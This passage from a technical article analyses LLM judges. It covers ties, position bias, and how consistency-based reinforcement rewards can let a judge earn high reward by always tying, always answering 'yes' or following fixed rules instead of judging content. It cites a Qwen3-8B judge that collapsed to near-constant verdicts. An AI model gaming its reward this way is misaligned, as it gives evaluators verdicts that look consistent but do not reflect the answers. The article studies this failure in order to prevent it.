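A tolerance can create transitivity violations. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the tolerance is 1, neighbouring answers tie but the first and last do not.

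### Why the always-first judge still needs a swap

None of these methods catches a judge that always picks the first slot if the evaluator only repeats requests in the same order. Suppose this judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.95 on every call and the second answer 0.05:

| Method | Result on a retest | Result on a swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate beside consistency | 0% ties, 100% consistent | 0% ties, 0% consistent |
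| Decided pairs only | 100% consistent | 0% consistent |
| Forced choice | 100% consistent | 0% consistent |
| Varying the tolerance | 100% at any tolerance below 0.90 | 0% at any tolerance below 0.90 |

Adjusting for ties can't help, since the judge never ties. Its margin is always 0.90, so raising the tolerance changes nothing until it reaches 0.90, when every verdict becomes a tie. There are therefore no intermediate levels of decisiveness to plot.

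### When a tie is the right answer

Some questions have several equally good answers, like those in the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*. One of the subset's 102 prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A judge forced to choose between "red" and "green" must choose arbitrarily, and if its verdicts are used in training, the model could learn to favour one colour.

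The 21 highest-ranked models in the 2025 results scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on the Ties subset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, but it scored 92.1 on a subset that tests whether judges can recognise off-topic answers. The Ties score also depends on rejecting wrong answers, so it doesn't isolate how the models treated equally good answers. The contrast still suggests that recognising bad answers and treating good answers alike are partly separate abilities.

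A pair can also lack a single correct verdict because the criterion is unclear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for a rating. A forced-choice question requires one option, while a response-set question lets the rater select every option that seems reasonable. A comment might count as toxic in one cultural context and not in another, so a careful rater could select both "yes" and "no".

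Forcing raters to pick one option can make two of them appear to disagree when they hold the same view. Suppose a human and a judge both consider either answer reasonable on 40 of 100 comments, and agree on a single answer for the other 60. If the human says "yes" when in doubt and the judge says "no", their measured agreement is 60%, even though they consider the same answers reasonable on every comment. A second judge that says "yes" when in doubt, as the human does, could misread some of the 60 clear cases and still agree with the human more often than the first judge does.

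Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. This is evidence against treating forced-choice human labels as the final standard, at least for criteria as open to interpretation as toxicity.

Tie rates also depend on the questions. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines websites where users compare answers from two chatbots and can declare a draw. It finds that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict draws better than the gap between the two chatbots' overall ratings. On a very easy question, both chatbots are likely to succeed, so a draw is more likely. Two judges' tie rates are therefore comparable only if the judges saw the same questions.

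When human labels include ties, an evaluator can check whether a judge ties the same pairs that humans do. Deutsch and colleagues use precision, the share of the metric's ties that humans also tied, and recall, the share of human ties that the metric also tied. A judge that always ties has perfect recall, but its precision equals the share of all pairs that humans tied.

### What a tie costs

Even when one answer is better, a tie may be preferable to a wrong verdict. Usami and colleagues published the counts needed to weigh one against the other. In their study of 102 items, each judge received 204 signal calls with the neutral prompt and 204 with the strict one:

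| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid | Accuracy when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 | 85.3% |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate when it named a winner, but it made 48 fewer correct choices and 19 fewer wrong ones. Correct choices therefore made up about 72% of the net drop in verdicts.

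Usami and colleagues propose a loss formula for deciding whether such an exchange is worthwhile. It includes a term for false preferences on exact clones, but Qwen2.5-32B named no winner on clones with either prompt, so only the part for signal pairs matters here:

$$L=\lambda_W\,P(\text{wrong})+\lambda_T\,P(\text{tie})+\lambda_I\,P(\text{invalid}).$$

Each $\lambda$ is the cost of one outcome. If a wrong or invalid verdict costs 1 and a tie costs $\lambda_T$, the total cost over 204 calls is $35+\lambda_T$ with the neutral prompt and $17+67\lambda_T$ with the strict one. These are equal when

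$$\lambda_T=\frac{35-17}{67-1}=\frac{18}{66}\approx0.27.$$

The strict prompt is better only if a tie is less than about 0.27 times as bad as a wrong verdict. If invalid output is treated as five times as bad as a wrong verdict, which is one of the weights Usami and colleagues consider, the limit falls to about 0.21.

Whether a tie deserves such a small penalty depends on how it is resolved. If the system breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks the worse answer half the time, so the penalty should be 0.5 and the neutral prompt is better. If a human reviews each tie, the penalty should reflect the reviewer's time, and the strict prompt might be worth using when mistakes have serious consequences.

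For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so it is worse no matter how a tie is weighed against a wrong choice. The same was true for Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, though their counts changed by only a few calls. Asking a judge to be more cautious therefore doesn't reliably turn wrong choices into ties.

The strict prompt also affected the two orders differently. Qwen2.5-32B's correct verdicts fell from 89 to 47 in one order but only from 79 to 73 in the other. So under that prompt, it picked the better answer in only one order on at least 26 of the 102 pairs. A tolerance applied equally to both orders is easier to interpret than a wording change that affects them so unevenly.

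These calculations count every tie on a signal pair as a failure. But some of the preferred answers may be only slightly better, and a judge told to ignore immaterial differences was right to tie on those pairs.

### Close pairs and whole rankings

As noted earlier, mistakes on close pairs do less damage to a ranking than mistakes on distant ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters*, published in September 2026, makes this argument with the Bradley–Terry model. If two texts differ in strength by $\Delta$, the stronger one wins with probability

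$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly $|\Delta|$, the size of the gap between the two texts. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger text should win only 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is unsurprising and changes the logarithm by 0.1. At a gap of 3, the stronger text should win 95.3% of the time, and a reversal changes the logarithm by 30 times as much. Swap consistency gives both reversals the same weight.

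The table gives the study's results for the school texts, which the judges compared by how easy they were to understand, without a tie option. The last column gives the correlation between each judge's ranking and the ranking by teachers:

| Judge | Swap consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
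| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Every judge was less consistent on close pairs. Whenever Gemma-3-4B was inconsistent, it picked the first slot both times, which happened on 78% of its pairs. Yet its ranking was almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. On a collection of student essays, Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 34% of pairs and had a correlation of 0.668, while GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 73% and had a correlation of 0.674.

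A judge can recover a ranking from so few stable verdicts because each text appears in many pairs. Each of the 200 texts in the collection could be compared with 199 others. If 22% of those comparisons gave a stable winner, each text would still have about 44 stable verdicts, mostly against texts of clearly different difficulty. The slot preferences cancel when the evaluator counts both orders.

Consistency may still matter. Gemma-3-4B was well behind the best judges on the school texts and, according to the paper, can't separate texts in the middle of the ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56. The correlation wasn't statistically significant, but 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

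According to the study, a transitivity violation may also not always be a mistake. When the evaluator counted reversed pairs as ties, 27.2% of Gemma-3-4B's triples of school texts had two ties and one winner, which fits no ranking. But a judge that can detect only large differences should produce this pattern whenever two small gaps add up to a large one. For example, if scores within 1 point of each other count as tied, 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 3 beats 1.

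## When training for consistency rewards degenerate judges

Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. In reinforcement learning, the judge produces many verdicts, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded verdicts more likely. If a judge would get more reward by ignoring the answers than by judging them honestly, training may make an honest judge degenerate.

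### What each reward pays

Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and an honest judge picks it 80% of the time, independently in each presentation order. If the reward is 1 whenever a judge gives the same content verdict in both orders, the honest judge gets $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ on average, while a judge that always declares a tie gets 1. If the reward is 1 only when a judge picks the better answer in both orders, the honest judge averages $0.8^2=0.64$ and the always-tie judge gets 0.

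| Judge | Agreement between orders | Right in one order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Always tie | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always first | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss, no ties | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Longer answer, which is better on 65% of pairs | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A developer can also mix the two aims. With a weight of $w$ on being right in one order and $1-w$ on agreement, the honest judge earns more than the always-tie judge when

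$$0.8w+0.68(1-w)>1-w,$$

which means that $w$ must be above about 0.29. If the first part of the reward requires the judge to be right in both orders, the limit is one-third.

These limits depend on accuracy. For a judge that is right with probability $a$ in each order, the first limit becomes

$$w>\frac{2(1-a)}{3-2a}.$$

Choosing honestly earns a higher reward than declaring a tie only if the weight on accuracy exceeds 0.09 for a judge that is right 95% of the time, 0.44 for one that is right 60% of the time, and 0.5 for one that is right half the time. A weight that rewards honest choices more than ties on average can therefore still reward ties more on hard pairs. Suppose the judge is always right on half the pairs and right 60% of the time on the rest. With a weight of 0.35, it earns 0.55 on a hard pair by choosing honestly and 0.65 by declaring a tie. Its best policy is to judge the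 easy pairs and declare ties on all the hard ones, even though its choices on those would have been better than chance.

### Why removing ties is not enough

Without a tie option, a judge can't always declare a tie, and one that always picks the first answer gets no reward for agreement. But a judge that follows any fixed rule about content still gets the maximum reward, whether it always prefers the longer answer, the alphabetically first one or the worse one.

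The six answers to a SAGE question form 15 pairs. There are 32,768 ways to pick a winner for every pair, and all of them would get full marks for agreement. If transitivity were rewarded too, only the 720 that fit a strict ranking would get full marks, but the correct ranking would still score no higher than its reverse.

Even a reward for being right in both orders can favour a crude rule. In the table, the length judge is right much less often than the honest judge but earns slightly more reward. This is because its mistakes fall on the same pairs in both orders, while the honest judge's mistakes often fall on different pairs. Rewarding each order separately would rank them correctly, with 0.80 for the honest judge and 0.65 for the length judge.

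### Where training leads from an ordinary judge

Training changes a judge in small steps from where it starts, and an agreement reward mostly strengthens the preferences the judge already has. So training doesn't necessarily produce the judge with the highest possible reward.

Suppose a judge without a tie option picks answer P with probability $p$ in either order. The chance of agreement is $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If $z$ is the log-odds of picking P, the slope of this reward is

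$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]=2p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The slope is positive when $p$ is above one-half and negative when it is below, so the judge moves towards whichever answer it already prefers. This can raise accuracy, since a judge that was right 80% of the time on every pair would end up right every time. But if it usually picked the worse answer on some pairs, it would learn to always pick the worse answer on those pairs.

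Similarly, if $p$, $q$ and $t$ are the probabilities of P, Q and a tie, the reward raises the log-score of a tie only when $t$ is greater than $p^2+q^2+t^2$. At 30% P, 20% Q and 50% ties, the sum of squares is 0.38, so ties become more common. At 70% P, 20% Q and 10% ties, it is 0.54, so ties become rarer. If training could change the judge's verdicts on each pair independently, rewarding agreement would make the judge always tie on pairs where it already ties often and rarely tie on others.

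However, a model uses the same parameters for every pair, so a change on one pair affects the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies how this can lead to collapse, though on reasoning problems rather than judging. In one common method, a model answers each problem several times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority. With three answers per problem, the expected push is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, half the slope above. The method often helps at first, but in the extreme the model gives the same answer to every problem.

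Ding explains this with a race between two processes. Each problem has some parameters of its own, which get only a small part of the training signal when there are many problems. A shared parameter, such as a general preference for one answer, collects signal from all of them. While the model is still undecided on most problems (in the simplest version, while it gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time), a small shared preference grows. If it grows large enough before the separate preferences settle, it overrides them. The number of problems at which this happens is roughly

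$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2G}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared preference, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding cites experiments by other researchers in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

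For a judge, the shared preference might be for "tie", "first" or "yes". Nobody seems to have tested Ding's threshold on judges, but the slope of the agreement reward has the same shape for them, which is a reason to expect a similar risk.

### J1's reward for being right in both orders

According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the dominant approach to training a judge gives a reward of 1 when the final verdict matches a trusted label and 0 otherwise. Judges are therefore not usually trained on agreement alone, and one that always ties gets no reward on pairs with a labelled winner.

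In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined such labels with a consistency requirement. They trained Llama judges on 22,000 pairs labelled without human annotators. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For ordinary chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and this served as the worse answer because it didn't quite fit the original. In one version, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and rewarded it only if it was right both times.

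They compared this version with simpler ones on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The first column is the average over the two orders:

| 8B judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders, separate rewards | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
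| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The stricter reward made verdicts more stable across the two orders, but no more accurate in a single order. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 percentage points. The share that it got wrong in both orders must also have risen, from about 22–24% to 27%. This matches the earlier arithmetic, since the reward favours a judge that is wrong about the same pairs in both orders. The lower instability of most fine-tuned judges on SAGE could have a similar cause.

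On JudgeBench, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, and reversals fell from 27.7% to 26.0%. Accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders. The 8B judge in the paper's main results has the same figures as the version with separate rewards, so those results aren't evidence for the stricter reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. It earned a reward only when it scored the answer labeled better above the other, so a judge that gave every answer a 7 would earn nothing. On PPE Correctness, equal scores fell from 25.1% of pairs to 9.4%. Correct orderings rose from 42.9% to 53.8%, while incorrect orderings rose less than half as much, by 4.8 points. This is fairly good evidence that a reward based on labels can reduce hedging without just breaking ties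 at random.

### FairJudge's consistency reward

A reward called a "consistency" reward may still depend on labels. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) aimed to make a judge's separate scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. Their main text describes a reward that is higher when the two formats lead to equivalent outcomes. Based on that description alone, a judge that gave every answer a 7 and called every pair a tie would earn a high reward.

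The formula in their appendix works differently. It compares each output with a stored reference instead of with the judge's other output:

- A pairwise verdict earns 2 if it matches the order of the two reference scores, and 0 otherwise. A tie earns 2 only if the reference scores are equal.
- A score $s$ earns $\max(0,\,2-|g-s|)$, where $g$ is the reference score.
- A short pairwise label earns 2 if it is identical to the reference label.

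Ties made up 3.9% of the pairs that Yang and colleagues sampled for their training data. If the reinforcement-learning stage used a similar mix, a judge that always declared a tie would receive an average reward of about 0.08 out of 2 on pairwise verdicts. The formula for scores, by contrast, gives partial credit for near misses. A judge that always gave a 7 would receive 1 when the reference was 6 or 8, and an average of 1.33 if the references were spread evenly over 6, 7 and 8. Constant scores could therefore receive fairly high rewards if most of the reference scores were close together.

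FairJudge's scores and pairwise verdicts agreed in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. The gain may not come from this reward, because training had three stages and Yang and colleagues give no agreement figure for a version without the last one. On a test set with human labels, removing the last stage lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 74.5% and macro-F1 from 72.2 to 69.5. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three possible verdicts, so a judge that uses only one scores poorly.

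### Anchoring a judge to its frozen copy

When there are no labels, a developer can use the judge's own verdicts from before training as a fixed reference. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026). Their judges read a conversation with a chatbot and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the chatbot had broken any of 57 rules, a simplified version of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

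Liao and colleagues asked about the whole ruleset in one call and about each rule in a separate call. The verdict on the whole set should match the strictest verdict on any single rule:

$$Y_C=\max_i Y_i,$$

where "yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as one-half and "no" as 0. All six judges in their main study broke this rule often. They were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57, nearly always because they were more lenient when they saw the rules together. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set.

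A judge that gave the same answer to every question, whether "yes", "no" or "unsure", would be perfectly consistent. It would have earned the maximum reward if the reward had compared the judge's current verdicts with each other.

To avoid this, Liao and colleagues took two verdicts per rule from the untrained model and kept them fixed. For rule $i$, let $a_i$ be the share of these verdicts that are not "yes", and $b_i$ the share that are "no". The main reward for a verdict on the whole set is

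$$r=\begin{cases}1-\prod_i a_i & \text{for "yes"}\\[2pt] \prod_i a_i-\prod_i b_i & \text{for "unsure"}\\[2pt] \prod_i b_i & \text{for "no".}\end{cases}$$

The main reward estimates the probability that the judge's verdict matches the strictest of the untrained model's separate verdicts on each rule. If the untrained model answered "yes" both times for any rule, a verdict of "yes" earns 1. If it answered "yes" once and "no" once for each of three rules, and "no" both times for all the others, "yes" earns $1-0.5^3=0.875$ and "no" earns 0.125. Smaller rewards encourage the judge to list every rule and to give an overall verdict that fits its own list.

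The judge could also have become more consistent by changing its verdicts on individual rules. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues added a forward KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from the original's on questions about individual rules. The penalty averages over the original model's answers, so it is especially large when the trained model has almost stopped giving an answer that the original gave fairly often. They removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original on questions about the whole ruleset, because those were the verdicts they wanted to change.

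For Gemma-4-31B, training cut inconsistency on 500 new conversations from 0.709 to 0.375. It changed 3.7% of the model's verdicts on individual rules and 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set of rules. The model's reasoning about the whole set grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and Liao and colleagues observed that the model examined each rule in more depth.

### What a constant "yes" would have scored

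If nearly all of the original Gemma's inconsistencies were lenient, its results imply that at least one rule got a "yes" or "unsure" when judged on its own in roughly 71% of the conversations. Assuming that "unsure" was rarely the strictest verdict, a judge that always answered "yes" to the whole set would have been inconsistent in at most about 29% of the conversations, compared with 37.5% for the trained judge.

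With 57 rules, a constant "yes" can score well even if most rules are seldom broken. If a model randomly found a violation by mistake in 2% of separate checks, at least one "yes" would appear in 68% of conversations that broke no rule. At 5%, one would appear in 95% of them. Random errors probably don't explain most of the inconsistency, because it hardly changed when Liao and colleagues used the majority of five verdicts per rule. But reliably being too strict about a few rules would have the same effect, and majority voting wouldn't remove it. Several of the 57 rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", are easy to apply too strictly.

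Liao and colleagues checked that the trained Gemma still gave all three verdicts, and they treat this as evidence that it hadn't learned to repeat one answer. The check rules out a constant judge, but it doesn't show that the verdicts depended on the conversations. Suppose the separate verdicts imply "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. A judge that always answers "no" at first is inconsistent in 80% of them. If it learns to answer "yes" at random 60% of the time, its inconsistency falls to 44% and it gives both answers, even though neither depends on the conversation.

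The number of changed verdicts is more informative. Training changed 36.4% of Gemma's verdicts on the whole set and reduced inconsistency by 33.4 percentage points, so very few of the changes can have increased inconsistency. Changing "no" to "yes" at random would have made some consistent verdicts inconsistent. Leaving aside "unsure" and random variation between calls, such random changes would fit the figures only if about 3% of the conversations had no violation under the separate checks. So either the changes largely followed the content, or a constant "yes" would have been almost perfectly consistent. Comparing how often the trained judge said "yes" in conversations with and without a separate violation would show which is true.

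### The collapse of Qwen3-8B

When Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same method, inconsistency fell substantially, but the trained judge almost always answered "yes" about the whole set. Training changed 81.6% of its verdicts on the whole set and 10.3% of those on individual rules.

This is the clearest published example of a judge's verdicts collapsing during consistency training. There seem to be few others, probably in part because most judge training uses labels. Some collapses may also go unnoticed, because a paper can report better consistency without showing how often the judge gave each verdict.

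If Qwen's separate checks found a violation in nearly every conversation, a careful judge would also answer "yes" nearly every time, so Qwen's behaviour doesn't prove that it stopped using the conversations. But the training did little to prevent a judge from answering "yes" without checking. The penalty protected only the separate-rule verdicts, and the reward for "yes" was high whenever any rule had been marked as broken. Liao and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the lowest inconsistency on 300 development conversations, which would favour a constant "yes" if violations were common. Adding conversations that clearly break no rule would have exposed a judge that always answers "yes", as signal pairs expose one that always declares a tie.

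A judge trained to match an anchor also learns the anchor's errors. Liao and colleagues note that training the separate verdicts to match the whole-ruleset verdict would be equally valid, and that developers should state which direction they choose. We therefore can't tell from the fall in inconsistency whether the trained Gemma became more accurate or merely stricter.

### Learning labels from consistency alone

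Researchers faced the same problem when they tried to extract a model's knowledge without labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations. For each question, it gives one probability, $p^+$, that "yes" is the right answer and another, $p^-$, that "no" is. The two should add up to 1, but a classifier that always answers 0.5 satisfies this without knowing anything. The training loss therefore has a second term:

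$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss measures consistency, and the second penalises a lack of confidence. Giving both statements in a pair a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, while giving one 0.9 and the other 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01. But a classifier that gives every "yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "no" statement a probability of 0 has a loss of 0. To make this solution harder to learn, the method first subtracts the average activation for "yes" statements from each "yes" activation, and does the same for "no" statements. This removes the most obvious trace of the word itself. The loss is also the same for a correct set of answers and its exact opposite.

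Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a different approach, Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-I.$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Wen and colleagues say that the sum alone would allow the same label on every example. If a model has seen only "True", it might predict the next "True" with a probability of 0.99, for a log loss of just 0.01. The loss rises to 0.22 per example for a sensible set of mixed labels that it predicts with a probability of 0.8.

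They therefore add simple logical rules. Two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. These rules prevent all the labels from being "True". But read literally, they allow all the labels to be "False". For comparisons, that would mean neither answer is ever better, as with the judge that always declares a tie. A stricter rule requiring exactly one of the two comparisons to be true would exclude this case.

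The results don't suggest that this happened. The search starts with a few random labels and adds new ones according to the model's own predictions, so the content of each example affects its label. On one benchmark of truthfulness and one of mathematical correctness, models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct ones. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs, then used those pairs to train a judge for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with a judge based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

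To show where the method fails, they built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. A judge trained for coherence could read every poem carefully and still apply the wrong standard.

### Keeping the verdicts varied

An entropy term that rewards variety across a batch of examples offers some protection against constant verdicts. The consistency term still rewards giving the same verdict whenever an example is repeated. Together they resemble mutual information, which is also high when verdicts are stable for each item and vary between items.

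Image researchers had used such terms before. In 2023, Silva and Ramírez Rivera, in *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views over Random Partitions*, trained a model to put two altered versions of the same image into the same group. With the consistency loss alone, every image ended up in one group. Their basic remedy was

$$L=L_{\text{consistency}}-\lambda H(\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average distribution over groups in a batch and $H$ is its entropy. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model still collapses. If it is too large, the model spreads images evenly at the expense of putting similar ones together. They found the weight hard to set, because a value that worked under one set of conditions failed under another, so they divided the groups into random subsets and applied both terms within each.

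A judge's correct verdicts may be far from evenly split. Suppose 80% of conversations break a rule. A perfect judge's verdicts then have an entropy of 0.72 bits, but the maximum for two verdicts is 1 bit. The judge can reach that maximum by consistently answering "no" to 30 of the 80 rule-breaking conversations in every 100. An agreement reward doesn't penalise these mistakes, so any positive weight on entropy rewards the judge for making them. Training would need labels or another anchor to penalise them. Varied verdicts also don't rule out a fixed preference for longer answers, since the longer answer will be P in some pairs and Q in others.

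The developer has to preserve variety in the judge's verdicts before they become constant. Once the judge returns a tie every time, the rewards in each GRPO group are equal, so training has no signal to change the judge. This happens even if training rewards correctness and every tie earns 0.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model trained on its own majority answers collapses, but not whether it does. Adding a term that keeps the answers varied can prevent collapse if the term has enough weight. The weight needed doesn't depend on the learning rate (assuming exact gradients) if the term goes through every step that the reward does, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the term skips one of those steps, the weight needed changes with the learning rate or with the model's current behaviour.

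Ding tested a bonus for variety across a batch. In the simple model, a weight of at most one-half was enough to stop all the problems from drifting to the same answer. The bonus also reduced this drift in the small Transformer, but the instability moved to another pattern shared across the problems. The model lost accuracy even though its answers stayed balanced overall.
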